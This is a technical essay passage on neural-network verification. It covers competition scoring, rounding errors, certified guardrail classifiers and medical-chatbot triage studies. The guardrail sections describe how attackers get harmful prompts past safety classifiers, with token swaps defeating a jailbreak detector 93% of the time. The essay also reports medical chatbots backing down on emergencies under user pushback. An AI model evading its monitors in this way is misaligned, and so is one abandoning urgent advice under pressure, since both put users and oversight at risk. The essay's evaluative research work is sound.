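The counterexamples are easy to find. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic program by Konstantin Kaulen, found one in each of the 662 faulty boxes using projected gradient descent, the same kind of attack that the researchers used in training. When the attack fails, the program tries to prove the property with linear bounds, without splitting the problem. HotFlip missed many weaknesses in 2019, but its search was harder because it was limited to real misspellings, while an attack on vectors can move to any point in the box.

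A developer could therefore have found these 662 failures without a verifier. The verifier is useful for the other 418 boxes, where the attack failed, because a failed attack does not prove that the property holds. SuperSimple's bounds proved the property for only 161 of these boxes. The remaining 257 needed more powerful methods, such as the branch and bound in α,β-CROWN.

### Why a wrong answer costs so much

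A correct answer earns 10 points, no answer earns 0, and a wrong answer costs 150. The organisers then scale the points so that the best program on each benchmark gets 100. There is no bonus for speed. A program that guesses, and is right with probability p, gains on average only if

10p − 150(1 − p) > 0,

which means that p must be above 93.75%.

The penalty is severe because users have to take most proofs on trust. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a program that claims a proof usually reports only the word "unsat". For most instances, the organisers don't know the right answer in advance either. If two programs disagree, the one that reports a counterexample has to produce it. If the counterexample passes the check, the other program's "unsat" counts as wrong. A false proof therefore goes unpenalised unless another program finds a counterexample.

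A program that ran SuperSimple's attack and answered "unsat" whenever the attack failed would have received full marks on safeNLP in 2026 without proving anything. SobolBox has worked in a similar way. It searches for the highest and lowest outputs by sampling and optimisation, and may report "unsat" if the range it finds contains no violation. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound".

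On a 2026 benchmark of small image transformers, ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. Nobody produced a counterexample, so ACT got full marks. But the benchmark's creators had removed most of the images for which an attack succeeded, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. The competition gives little evidence about whether all 200 of its proofs are correct.

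Two other benchmarks test soundness more directly. SAT ReLU consists of artificial problems whose answers are known by construction, and SoundnessBench includes counterexamples that ordinary attacks struggle to find. α,β-CROWN gave only one wrong answer in 2026, on SoundnessBench, where NeuralSAT gave eight.

### What the wrong answers were

Output errors, as well as false proofs, can count as wrong answers. Agate's 661 wrong answers on safeNLP in 2026 appear to come from a last-minute bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples. In 2024 the organisers penalised NeuralSAT and CORA on other benchmarks for correct answers in the wrong format. When Brix and colleagues corrected this, NeuralSAT rose from last place to second.

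Marabou's 402 wrong answers in 2024 are more worrying, because Casadio and colleagues relied on Marabou for most of their results. That year, α,β-CROWN proved the property for 421 boxes and Marabou for only 300. Marabou left three instances unanswered, so it must have reported counterexamples that failed the check on at least 118 boxes where the property holds. The other wrong answers could be false proofs or faulty counterexamples.

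This also bears on the gap of six percentage points between Marabou and α,β-CROWN in the researchers' own comparison. Time limits seemed the most likely cause, but Marabou rarely ran out of time on the same kind of network in the competition. False counterexamples could also explain the gap, if the version the researchers used had the same fault.

Competitors also find each other's errors. The α,β-CROWN team discovered that in 2024 Marabou had reported proofs on the image-transformer benchmark where counterexamples were expected. The Marabou team traced the problem to Gurobi, a commercial optimiser that Marabou uses, which could report that no solution existed when one did.

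Penalties can change the ranking too. NeuralSAT's 86 wrong answers on safeNLP reduced its 2026 score for the benchmark to zero. If it had left those instances unanswered, NeuralSAT would have finished third overall instead of fourth, about one point ahead of PyRAT.

As a long-term goal, Ladner and colleagues want to require every program to supply a checkable proof with each "unsat".

### Proofs and rounding

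The 2025 results contain a contradiction. α,β-CROWN received points for refuting the property on 647 boxes and proving it on the other 433. SobolBox received points for proving it on 795. The organisers must therefore have accepted both a proof and a refutation as correct on at least 362 boxes.

The organisers found that, because of rounding, the same counterexample could produce slightly different outputs on different hardware. For the main 2025 results, they accepted a counterexample as fully valid only if it broke the specification with no allowance for error when they ran it. In a second evaluation, which allowed an error of one millionth, SobolBox's wrong answers on safeNLP rose from 21 to 403.

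Rounding may also have contributed. Attacks often push inputs to the edge of the box, where rounding can move them just outside. For example, a computer using 32-bit numbers stores 0.1 as about 0.1000000015, which is above an upper limit of 0.1.

Allowing a small error on the input creates a different problem, because it enlarges the box. Suppose the upper limit is 0.1 and the network makes mistakes only above 0.1000005. The property holds, and a verifier can prove it. But with a tolerance of one millionth, an input of 0.1000008 would count as a counterexample.

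The 2026 rules therefore treat inputs and outputs differently. The input must lie exactly within the specified limits. The organisers then run the network on it with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running neural networks. If the output breaks the specification exactly, the counterexample is correct, and any program that reported a proof gets a penalty. If the output breaks it only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the counterexample goes into a separate class that still earns full points but doesn't count against another program's proof.

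The stricter input rule may explain some of the new wrong answers from nnenum and NeuralSAT, which gave no wrong answers on safeNLP in 2025. The rule can't be the whole explanation, because both programs also proved the property for fewer boxes than before.

The separate class is needed because a proof and a running network use different arithmetic. Take a network that computes

y = 0.6 − (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)

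and a specification that allows only the input (0.1, 0.2, 0.3) and requires y to be at least 0. In real arithmetic, y is exactly 0, so the property holds. But a computer that uses standard 64-bit numbers and adds from left to right gets a sum slightly above 0.6, and y comes out at about −10⁻¹⁶. The running network breaks a specification that a verifier has correctly proved. If the computer adds x₂ and x₃ first, y is 0 again.

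Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the new rule doesn't remove this difficulty. Using one version of ONNX Runtime makes the verdicts reproducible, but another program might still produce a different verdict on a borderline case. The check also applies only to counterexamples, so it doesn't show whether a proof holds for the network as it actually runs.

A developer can reduce this risk by proving a stronger property than needed, such as that the score for "medical" is always at least 0.001 higher than any other. In networks this small, rounding normally changes the scores by much less than that. PyRAT's developers say its results are sound under floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor.

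### How far this is from a language system

safeNLP appears to be the only text benchmark among the 30 in the 2026 competition. Most of the others concern images, aircraft, power grids, databases or controllers. One new benchmark, smart_turn_multimodal, may concern conversation, judging by its name, but the competition report doesn't describe it. The two leading programs found counterexamples for all 50 of its instances. None of the benchmarks described contains a language model.

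The results on safeNLP show that verifying a small classifier on top of a sentence encoder is now practical. Two programs can prove or disprove the safety property for any of these boxes within 20 seconds, so a developer could repeat the whole test after every round of training. But a perfect score doesn't show whether the encoder maps a new medical question into the right box.

The image transformers better indicate how hard it would be to include the encoder. They have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, while the sentence encoder has about 22 million. Even for these small networks, α,β-CROWN proved the property for only 61.5% of the instances in 2026, given 100 seconds per instance and pixel changes of at most 1/255 of the full range.

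The difficulty of verification depends on more than a network's size. α,β-CROWN also proved all 18 properties of VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. That network consists mostly of convolutions and ReLUs, which are much easier to bound than attention, and some of the properties allow only a few pixels to change.

The competition's new specification format, VNN-LIB 2.0, can describe properties that involve several networks or several runs of the same network, which version 1.0 could not. A future text benchmark could therefore test more useful properties, such as a classifier's fairness or its equivalence to a larger network. safeNLP is available in the new format but still tests only whether each box gets the right class.

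## Guardrail classifiers for language models

Companies that offer chatbots often use additional classifiers alongside the language model. According to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, these guardrail classifiers screen an AI product's inputs and outputs. One might block a request for help with a weapon before the model answers it, or stop an abusive answer before the user sees it. There is no common standard for evaluating guardrail classifiers.

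The evidence that guardrail classifiers work comes mostly from red-teaming, in which people try to get harmful requests past them. This can't rule out attacks that nobody has tried. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype that withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming but refused too many harmless requests. A later version did about as well on synthetic tests and raised the refusal rate by only 0.38%.

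In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins and colleagues (2026) looked for a proof instead. They trained their own three guardrail classifiers, starting from BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, so the results don't describe any deployed product. The training data came from *AEGIS2.0*, a safety dataset that Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) built for training guardrail classifiers. They tested the classifiers on 100 harmful and 100 harmless records from Toxigen, a machine-generated collection of hate speech, much of it implicit.

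### Verifying only the last layer

Each of the three classifiers has two parts. A transformer turns the message into a vector x of d numbers, and a last layer computes

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d·x_d + b
score = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The second formula is the sigmoid, which converts z, called the logit, into a score between 0 and 1. The classifier flags the message if the score is above a threshold τ.

Because bounds on deep transformers are too loose to be useful, Kezins and colleagues verified only the classifier's last layer and left the transformer out of the proof. With Llama-3.1-8B, this layer takes a vector of 4,096 numbers as input. It has one weight for each number and a bias, for a total of 4,097 parameters, or about one in two million of the model's parameters.

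The specification for the last layer is based on 10,000 harmful Toxigen prompts. Each transformer converts the prompts to vectors, which are rotated in a way similar to ANTONIO and then enclosed in boxes. Two versions were tried, one with a single box for all the prompts and one with a separate box for each cluster of similar vectors. The property to prove is that every vector in a box scores above the threshold.

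This needs no solver. Suppose the box allows each xᵢ to lie between lᵢ and uᵢ. The term wᵢxᵢ is smallest at lᵢ if wᵢ is positive and at uᵢ if wᵢ is negative. Since the coordinates of a box vary independently, one corner has the smallest value of every term at once, and its logit is

z_min = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b.

The sigmoid always rises with z, so this corner also has the lowest score in the box. If that score is above τ, the property holds everywhere in the box; otherwise, the corner is a counterexample. Each coordinate appears only once in the formula, so this bound is exact, unlike most interval bounds. Computing it takes about as long as running the last layer once.

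For example, let w = (2, −1) and b = 0.5, and suppose that two harmful prompts have the vectors (0, 0) and (1, 1). The smallest box around them is the unit square. Its lowest logit is

z_min = 2 × 0 − 1 × 1 + 0.5 = −0.5,

at the corner (0, 1), where the score is 0.38. With a threshold of 0.5, the box fails. The two prompts themselves score 0.62 and 0.82, so the classifier flags both. The only failure is in a part of the box where there is no data.

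### Why every box failed

For all three classifiers, every configuration of boxes contained a counterexample at every threshold tested. Kezins and colleagues conclude that the classifiers have safety holes despite good test results, and that red-teaming alone cannot replace verification.

A short argument, which is not theirs, suggests that verification contributed little to this finding. Take the vectors p₁, …, pₙ of the harmful prompts. Their convex hull consists of all the weighted averages

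x = λ₁p₁ + … + λₙpₙ,

where the weights λ are never negative and add up to 1. Because the last layer is linear, the logit of x is the same weighted average of the prompts' logits:

z(x) = λ₁z(p₁) + … + λₙz(pₙ).

An average cannot be lower than its lowest member, so if all the prompts pass, the whole hull passes. If one prompt fails, every region that contains it also fails. Running the classifier on the prompts is therefore enough to determine whether the hull passes. A box can give a different result only because it adds vectors that are not averages of the data, such as the corner (0, 1) in the example.

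Kezins and colleagues ran the classifiers on the 10,000 prompts. The lowest scores were 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama, far below the thresholds of 0.48, 0.37 and 0.80, so a single box around all the prompts was certain to fail verification. The researchers reasonably cite the low scores as confirmation that their counterexamples are more than artefacts of the boxes' shape. The scores also mean that ordinary testing was enough to find the misses.

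The small test had already shown the problem for BERT and GPT-2, which missed 14 and 15 of the 100 harmful records, respectively. Llama had caught all 100, so its low scores were new information, but they also came from ordinary testing, with more prompts.

The argument is less conclusive for the clustered boxes. The published minimum scores cover all 10,000 prompts together, so they don't show whether the worst prompts are in any cluster. Kezins and colleagues seem to have used density-based clustering, which usually excludes isolated points as noise. If it excluded the low-scoring prompts, the clustered boxes may have failed only at empty corners.

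Such failures are likely in high dimensions even for a good classifier. Suppose each of Llama's 4,096 coordinates can raise or lower the logit by one unit from its value at the centre of the box. The logit at the worst corner is then 4,096 units lower than at the centre. If each coordinate raised or lowered the logit at random, the total change would typically be about 64 units. Whether the box passes verification therefore depends on a combination of values that real messages may never come close to.

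The results also don't show how many boxes failed. A configuration gets the same "sat" whether one box is bad or every box is, whereas Casadio and colleagues reported the share of boxes that their verifiers could prove.

Some of the misses may be disputes about labels. In one published example, the user's prompt is a list of sexist remarks, and the model's response is a harmless fragment about news articles from Philadelphia. Whether a guardrail should flag this exchange depends on whether it is meant to judge the prompt or the response. In the other example, the response repeats the prompt's slur about Chinese people, so the guardrail clearly should have flagged it.

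### What the coverage figures measure

Since no box passed, Kezins and colleagues also computed a probability. They fitted a Gaussian mixture, a combination of one or more bell-shaped clouds, to the vectors of the harmful prompts. Each cloud c has a weight πc, a centre μc and a covariance matrix Σc, which records how widely the coordinates spread and how they vary together. A linear layer turns a bell-shaped cloud of vectors into a bell curve of logits, with

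mean = w·μc + b
variance = wᵀΣc·w.

A standard table gives the share of the curve above the threshold's logit, ln(τ/(1 − τ)). The coverage is the sum of these shares, weighted by πc.

Coverage is therefore the probability that the guardrail flags a random vector from the fitted mixture. The paper calls coverage certified, but the calculation is exact only if harmful messages follow the mixture, which nobody has proved. Even if those in Toxigen did, a user trying to get past the guardrail would not pick messages at random from that distribution.

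The next table compares coverage with the results of ordinary testing. The number of harmless records flagged is calculated from the published precision and recall. Kezins and colleagues used two thresholds for BERT and GPT-2. The higher one best balances catching harmful records and passing harmless ones, while the lower one catches every harmful record in the test. For Llama, the two thresholds are the same.

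| Classifier | Threshold | Harmful flagged, of 100 | Harmless flagged, of 100 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 86 | 6 | 55% |
| BERT | 0.13 | 100 | 59 | 100% |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 85 | 25 | 90% |
| GPT-2 | 0.15 | 100 | 83 | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 100 | 3 | 80% |

GPT-2 has the highest coverage at the balanced thresholds but the lowest AUC, the usual measure of a classifier's quality. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful message scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 0.82 for GPT-2, 0.96 for BERT and 0.99 for Llama.

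A classifier can have high coverage and a low AUC because coverage ignores harmless messages. One that gave every message a score of 0.9 would have 100% coverage at any threshold below 0.9, but an AUC of only 0.5. GPT-2's threshold is also much lower than Llama's, so harmful vectors exceed it more easily, but it produces 25 false alarms instead of 3. At that threshold, GPT-2 flags 83 of the 100 harmless records, so its 98% coverage is little evidence that it can tell harmful messages from harmless ones.

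BERT's coverage also rose, from 55% to 100%, when the threshold was lowered from 0.48 to 0.13, and the position of the scores explains this. BERT's mixture has only one cloud, so coverage depends only on the average and spread of the prompts' logits. The two published figures imply that the average logit corresponds to a score between 0.48 and about 0.50, at most slightly above the original threshold. When scores are bunched around the threshold, lowering it to 0.13 catches nearly all of them. Kezins and colleagues interpret the change as instability in how BERT represents harm, but it may only reflect where the threshold was.

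The 55% coverage also fits poorly with the test, in which BERT caught 86 of the 100 harmful records. Either those records differ from the 10,000 prompts used to fit the mixture, or a single bell curve describes the scores badly. Counting how many of the 10,000 prompts scored above 0.48 would settle this without a mixture.

A full covariance matrix for Llama's vectors of 4,096 numbers has about 8.4 million separate entries, too many to estimate reliably from 10,000 prompts. Kezins and colleagues therefore used only the spread of each coordinate and ignored how the coordinates vary together. They warn that this may underestimate the true spread.

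Treating the coordinates as independent can also overestimate the logit's variance. In the earlier example, suppose the cloud is centred at (0.5, 0.5) and each coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.5. The average logit is 1. Assuming independence, the logit's variance is 4 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.25 = 1.25, and coverage at a threshold of 0.5 is about 81%. But if the coordinates always rise and fall together, as they do for the two prompts, the variance is only 0.25 and coverage is about 98%. Llama's 80% could therefore be too high or too low.

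### What a box that passed would prove

A better classifier might pass for some boxes. The value of the proof would then depend on how many new messages fall inside them.

Very few new harmful prompts would fall inside the convex hull of the known ones. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that in datasets with more than about 100 dimensions, new points almost never lie in the hull of the existing points. *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports the same for image classifiers in a learned space of only 64 dimensions. All known harmful prompts pass verification, and therefore so does their hull, but this guarantees almost nothing about new prompts.

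Boxes are roomier, but for Llama the single box had a recall of only 23%. This is presumably the share of other harmful prompts that fell inside it, since a box drawn around the original 10,000 would contain them all. Kezins and colleagues blame the number of dimensions, and a rough calculation supports them. In any one coordinate, the chance that a new prompt from the same source is higher or lower than all 10,000 earlier ones is 2 in 10,001. With 4,096 independent coordinates, the chance of staying within every range is

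(1 − 2/10,001)⁴⁰⁹⁶ ≈ 44%.

With 768 coordinates, the usual number for BERT, it would be 86%. Smaller boxes make this worse, because a cluster with few members has narrow ranges. For Llama, the clusters could have as few as 25 members, and using several boxes gave only marginal gains.

A more basic problem with verifying a linear layer alone is that the set of vectors it flags is already known exactly. The set consists of all vectors on one side of the flat boundary w·x + b = ln(τ/(1 − τ)), and any box that passes verification is part of it. To check whether a new message falls in a box, a developer must first run the transformer on it, and computing the score is then no harder than checking the box. A sample of harmful messages large enough to estimate how many fall inside the verified boxes would also show how many the classifier flags, which is at least as many. The proof does not show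 which messages the transformer puts on the wrong side of the boundary.

Kezins and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits, including that their method gives no guarantees about the transformer and that nobody can turn a counterexample back into text. Types of harm missing from the 10,000 prompts, such as encouragement of self-harm or help with chemical weapons, have no verified region. A more complicated region might fit the data better than a box, but the simple formula would no longer apply.

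They argue that the method makes audits practical because it is exact, gives the same answer every time and works on a deployed classifier without changing it. The whole study, including training, took about four hours of computing on GPUs. Finding a counterexample doesn't require anyone to write a harmful prompt, so an auditor could in principle find weaknesses that a red team had not thought of. For this, the method would need regions that contain many real harmful messages and little empty space.

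The formula could also be applied to the linear layers that some production systems use as monitors. According to *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), later work on Anthropic's classifiers combines them with linear probes, which read a language model's internal vectors directly. The same closed form works for such a probe, but the same objection applies.

### Later work on guarantees

No published reply to Kezins and colleagues seems to have appeared, but other researchers have since tried to give guardrails different guarantees. Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, did include the part of the network that reads the text, at the cost of making it very small. The classifier labels comments as toxic or not. It reads up to 64 words and updates a memory h of eight numbers after each word's vector u:

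new h = Ah + Bu.

The specification lets every coordinate of every word vector move by up to δ. As in Xie and Alanwar's work on Mamba, the interval bounds stay limited for texts of any length if uncertainty from earlier words fades. Here, it fades when the absolute values in each row of A add up to less than 1. When the largest row sum was 1.091, an error from the first word could grow about 260-fold over 64 words.

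Thapliyal added a training penalty that keeps the row sums below 1. This raised the certified share of correctly classified comments from 41% to 59% at δ = 0.0001, and from 0.3% to 26% at δ = 0.001. But the smaller distance is well below the typical change from a single typo, so certificates at that distance may cover no text except the original, the same weakness as in the 2021 certificates for toxic comments.

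The intervals can be wider than the true range of scores, although Thapliyal describes them as exact because the network is linear. For example, if two memory cells store the same input and the score is their difference, the score is always 0, but the intervals allow anything from −2δ to 2δ. Applying the closed form above to the score as a direct function of all the word vectors gives the exact range. The real certified shares could therefore be higher than the published ones.

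The same paper presents a larger detector for jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training). The proofs do not apply to this detector. It caught every harmful prompt under a fixed set of attacks, but an attacker who could see its scores and swap individual tokens got 93% of plain harmful requests past it.

A linear probe on the average of the token vectors did as well as or better than the larger detector on every measure of detection. The probe is also easier to certify, although Thapliyal argues that the larger detector's advantage is that only it can be certified. If no coordinate of any token vector moves by more than δ, no coordinate of the average does either, so the probe's logit can change by at most δ(|w₁| + … + |w_d|).

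Other methods treat the whole classifier as a black box and guarantee an error rate, rather than a result for a region of vectors. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) deals with attacks that unfold over several messages. It scores the conversation after each turn and ends it when the score crosses a threshold. To set the threshold, a developer collects malicious conversations and marks where each becomes unsafe. With 99 conversations and a target of 90%, the developer must choose a threshold that stops at least 90 of them in time.

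If a new malicious conversation comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any place when all 100 are ranked by how hard they are to stop. The threshold handles at least the 90 easiest, so it has at least a 90% chance of stopping the new one in time. This guarantee is much closer to what a developer wants to know than the coverage of a Gaussian mixture, because it includes the transformer, concerns real conversations and doesn't assume a bell curve.

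The guarantee assumes that future attackers will behave like those in the collection. This assumption is hard to defend for long because attackers adapt, and Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) reports an argument that no set of guardrails will hold against all attackers. The guarantee is also an average, so a particular kind of attack could succeed every time if it was rare in the collection. It puts no limit on false alarms.

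*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) uses similar mathematics to limit false alarms instead. When Claude Sonnet 4 screened emails, the method cut the share of legitimate emails flagged from 4.0% to 0.8%, but the share of bad emails caught fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) covers guardrails that consist of a language model with written instructions. It gives a way to search for instructions that keep the error rate below a chosen limit with high probability. This method, too, requires new messages to resemble those used to set the system up.

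A guarantee can also depend on the guardrail being right. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) has a language model go back and rewrite any claim that a guardrail classifies as unsafe, and computes an upper limit on the risk of the finished text. It defines that risk as 1 minus the guardrail's probability that the text is safe. If the guardrail gives a harmful answer a harm score of 0.003, as Llama did in its worst miss, that answer adds almost nothing to the measured risk.

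## What the guarantees cover, and what they mean for a medical chatbot

The table compares the main guarantees. Most of the parameter counts are rough.

| Work | What may vary | Texts or vectors | Part covered | Parameters | Certain or probabilistic | Effect of a paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Any word, swapped for a listed substitute | Texts | Whole classifier | 10⁵ | Certain | Falls outside the set |
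| Abad Rocamora and colleagues | One or two characters | Texts | Whole classifier | One convolutional layer | Certain | Falls outside |
| Du and colleagues | One word's vector, slightly | Vectors | Recurrent network after the word vectors | 10⁵ | Certain | Falls outside |
| Liu and colleagues | One word's vector, slightly | Vectors | Transformer after the word vectors | Up to 10⁷ | Certain | Falls outside |
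| Ye and colleagues | Any word, swapped for a listed synonym | Texts | Vote among altered copies | 10⁸ | Probabilistic | Falls outside |
| *CERT-ED* | A few words added, removed or replaced | Texts | Vote among altered copies | 10⁸ | Probabilistic | Usually takes too many edits |
| Kumar and colleagues | A limited number of added tokens | Texts | Rule applied around a filter | Any number | Certain, if the filter catches the original | Falls outside |
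| Casadio and colleagues | A sentence's vector, within a box around its rewordings | Vectors | Small classifier after the encoder | 4,226 | Certain | Covered if its vector lands in a verified box |
| *Beyond Red-Teaming* | A message's vector, within a box around harmful prompts | Vectors | Last layer | 4,097 for Llama | Certain, but no configuration passed | Not covered |
| *Conf-Guard* | The whole conversation, if it comes from the same source | Texts | Whole guardrail | Any number | Probabilistic | Covered on average |

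Nearly all of these guarantees start from messages that a person has labelled and extend each label to a set of close neighbours.

Neither kind of set is sure to include every paraphrase. Anyone can read a list of synonyms or count edits to see which texts a proof covers, but no list contains every way to ask a question. A box of sentence vectors can contain paraphrases that nobody thought of, but which ones it contains depends on the encoder, which the proof does not cover.

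The size of the network limits the choice of method. For text, the methods that bound the values in every layer have not scaled far beyond ten million parameters. The methods that work with BERT-sized models treat the network as a black box, but they either carry a risk of false certificates or, like erase-and-check, cover only one kind of change. Casadio and colleagues put the risk of a false result from probabilistic verifiers at typically 0.01%, but the settings in their table of smoothing methods allow a risk of 0.1% to 5%.

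*Conf-Guard* is the only method here whose guarantee takes in paraphrases of every kind, though it promises nothing about any particular message.

### A filter in front of a language model

Casadio and colleagues doubt that verifiers will ever scale to the size of language models. By their figures, the verifier α,β-CROWN can handle tens of millions of parameters, while current language models have billions. They therefore propose leaving the language model unverified and placing a small verified classifier in front of it. If the classifier labels a message as medical, the software redirects it to a tightly controlled, rule-based system, and otherwise the language model answers.

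Suppose a user asks such a chatbot, "Is it safe to take these painkillers with a glass of wine?" For the proof to keep this user safe, five things must hold:

1. The specification fits the need, so redirecting every medical question is the right policy.
2. The encoder puts the question's vector inside a verified box.
3. The classifier labels every vector in that box as medical. **This is the only link that the verifier proves.**
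4. The controlled system gives the user a sound answer.
5. No medical advice reaches the user by another route.

The proof also assumes that the deployed classifier has the same weights as the verified one and that rounding does not change its answer.

It is easy to check whether the encoder puts a particular question in a verified box, but impossible to guarantee that it will do so for every question. In the most informative experiment, the verified boxes probably contained about a quarter of the reworded questions. The classifier will usually give the right answer for the rest, but the evidence for that comes from testing.

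The filter gives every medical message the same label, so the rules behind it must tell them apart. A user who plans to drink a glass of wine needs different advice from one who has already taken twenty tablets with a bottle of wine.

The other ways around the filter are harder to block. A user might mention a headache tablet and then type "and with wine?", which contains nothing medical on its own. The developer could classify the whole conversation instead, but the boxes were built around single questions and may not suit longer texts. The language model might also give unrequested medical advice when asked about fasting or hiking, and a filter on the user's messages would not catch it. Casadio and colleagues suggest that their techniques could apply to guardrails on the output.

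Some failures appear only over several turns. *SIM-UT* (2026) tested medical chatbots for a hearing service in South Africa, diabetes coaching in Kenya and a respiratory programme in India, using two leading general models and one trained for medicine. The chatbots recognised emergencies but backed down when simulated users pushed back. Single-message tests do not detect this fault, and it would raise user satisfaction scores. The developers fixed the problems before releasing the revised safety layer or expanding existing services.

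### What a verified box adds at run time

Casadio and colleagues suggest that the deployed filter should flag a message if the classifier labels it as medical or if it falls inside a verified box. They reason correctly that the classifier can catch medical questions outside the boxes, but the boxes add nothing because the classifier already flags every message inside them.

Let P be the set of all vectors that the classifier labels medical, and let B₁, …, Bₖ be the verified boxes. The proof for each box says that every vector in it gets the label "medical", which means that Bᵢ ⊆ P. Therefore

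P ∪ B₁ ∪ … ∪ Bₖ = P.

The classifier already flags any message that falls in a verified box, so checking the boxes as well takes extra computation and catches no additional messages.

If a complete verifier finds a counterexample in a box that failed verification, the classifier misses at least one vector there, and flagging everything in the box would close that gap. A developer could do this for all 989 medical boxes with at most 989 × 30 × 2 = 59,340 comparisons per message, far less work than running the encoder. Every vector in every box would then be flagged by construction, without any proof. This would cause more false alarms, and nobody has measured how many harmless messages fall into the failed boxes.

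The proof is therefore more useful to developers before release than to the running system. It shows that the classifier treats a whole region correctly without such a patch, and an outside auditor can repeat the check. If the encoder and the boxes stay the same, developers can also use it as a regression test, verifying every box again after retraining the classifier to see which no longer pass. With a limit of 20 seconds per box, this takes at most five and a half hours for the medical filter. A new encoder requires new boxes, which makes the results harder to compare.

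Failed boxes also point to weak regions. If many of them surround questions about chest pain, the developer knows which examples to collect next.

The guarantees don't measure how many medical questions the filter will miss. With robust training, the medical classifier had a recall of 97.36%, so it would miss about 264 of 10,000 medical queries like those in the test. The proof guarantees only that none of the 264 lies in a verified box. If a quarter of the queries fall into verified boxes, all the misses are among the other 7,500, where the miss rate is 3.5%.

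The figure of 264 is uncertain. The boxes surround 989 of the dataset's 1,417 medical questions, which leaves at most 428 for measuring recall. With a sample that small, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 130 to 460, even if real queries resembled the test questions. On reworded questions, recall was 95.17%, which corresponds to 483 misses.

### From refusing to sorting by urgency

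The filter was designed for chatbots that should never give medical advice, but leading assistants now answer health questions by design. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 as a first point of contact for health questions, and its advice ranges from treatment at home to an immediate trip to the emergency room (Dennstädt, *ChatGPT Health*). Its first users did not include people in the EU, Switzerland or the UK (Pye, 2026, *ChatGPT Health fails to escalate half of medical emergencies, research finds*).

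*Should I Talk to ChatGPT Like It's My Doctor?* (Weinstock, 2026) cites OpenAI's figure of 40 million users a day who ask ChatGPT about health. If each asked one question, a filter with 97.36% recall would miss more than a million questions a day. The US government's chatbot also takes health questions. Gounder asked it 37 of them for *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*.

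For such a service, recognising that a question is medical is only the start. The property that matters is that the chatbot never treats a case as less urgent than it is. Suppose a classifier gives scores s_A to s_D for four levels of urgency, with D for emergencies. For a box around an emergency, the verifier would have to prove that

s_D > max(s_A, s_B, s_C).

For a box around a case at level C, either C or D would be safe, so the property is

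max(s_C, s_D) > max(s_A, s_B).

Current verifiers can handle conditions of this form. The boxes are the difficult part, because a single detail can change how urgent a case is. "I have a headache" and "I suddenly have the worst headache of my life" need different answers, but an encoder trained on general similarity may put them close together.

No box can supply information that the user leaves out. If someone mentions the headache but not that it came on suddenly, the right response is to ask how it started. A classifier that must assign a level of urgency to every message can do this only if "ask for more information" is one of its classes.

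### What happens when the public asks

The most informative experiment with users is a randomised study by Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them to name relevant conditions and choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants had to consult one of three language models. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

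The table shows how often each model named a relevant condition when it received the whole scenario, how often it did so in conversation with a participant, and how often it chose the right course of action alone.

| Model | Condition, alone | Condition, in conversation | Course of action, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

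The participants did worse than the models. Those who used a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, significantly less often than the control group. They chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about as often as the control group.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in seven of those the user mentioned further symptoms later. Participants also ignored correct suggestions. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one got advice from the model to seek emergency care and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

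All three models are now old, and newer ones may generate better questions. But neither scores on medical exam questions nor results with simulated patients predicted the failures with real people, so higher scores on such tests are weak evidence that the problem is fixed.

The results of tests of urgency advice depend heavily on the test format. A study in *Nature Medicine* reported that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect how people typically use the service, according to Pulse. Pulse also quotes Azeem Majeed, a professor of primary care, warning that such tools may create "a false sense of reassurance".

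*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) supports part of OpenAI's objection. It tested six leading models on the study's 60 published cases in several formats. The emergency rate rests on only four of those cases. The models underestimated the urgency of those four 17% of the time in the original format, 21% when they had to answer a naturally worded message by choosing a lettered option, and 50% when they could answer the same message freely. Every free answer counted as an error recommended same-day care, one level below an emergency. Many of the free answers also asked the patient to check or report something before deciding, which a single-message test cannot score.

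Those results make the 51.6% look less alarming, though same-day care can still be too late in an emergency. Developers also can't rely on a chatbot's stated confidence to identify the doubtful cases. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots rated an emergency as less urgent 23 times and reported high confidence every time.

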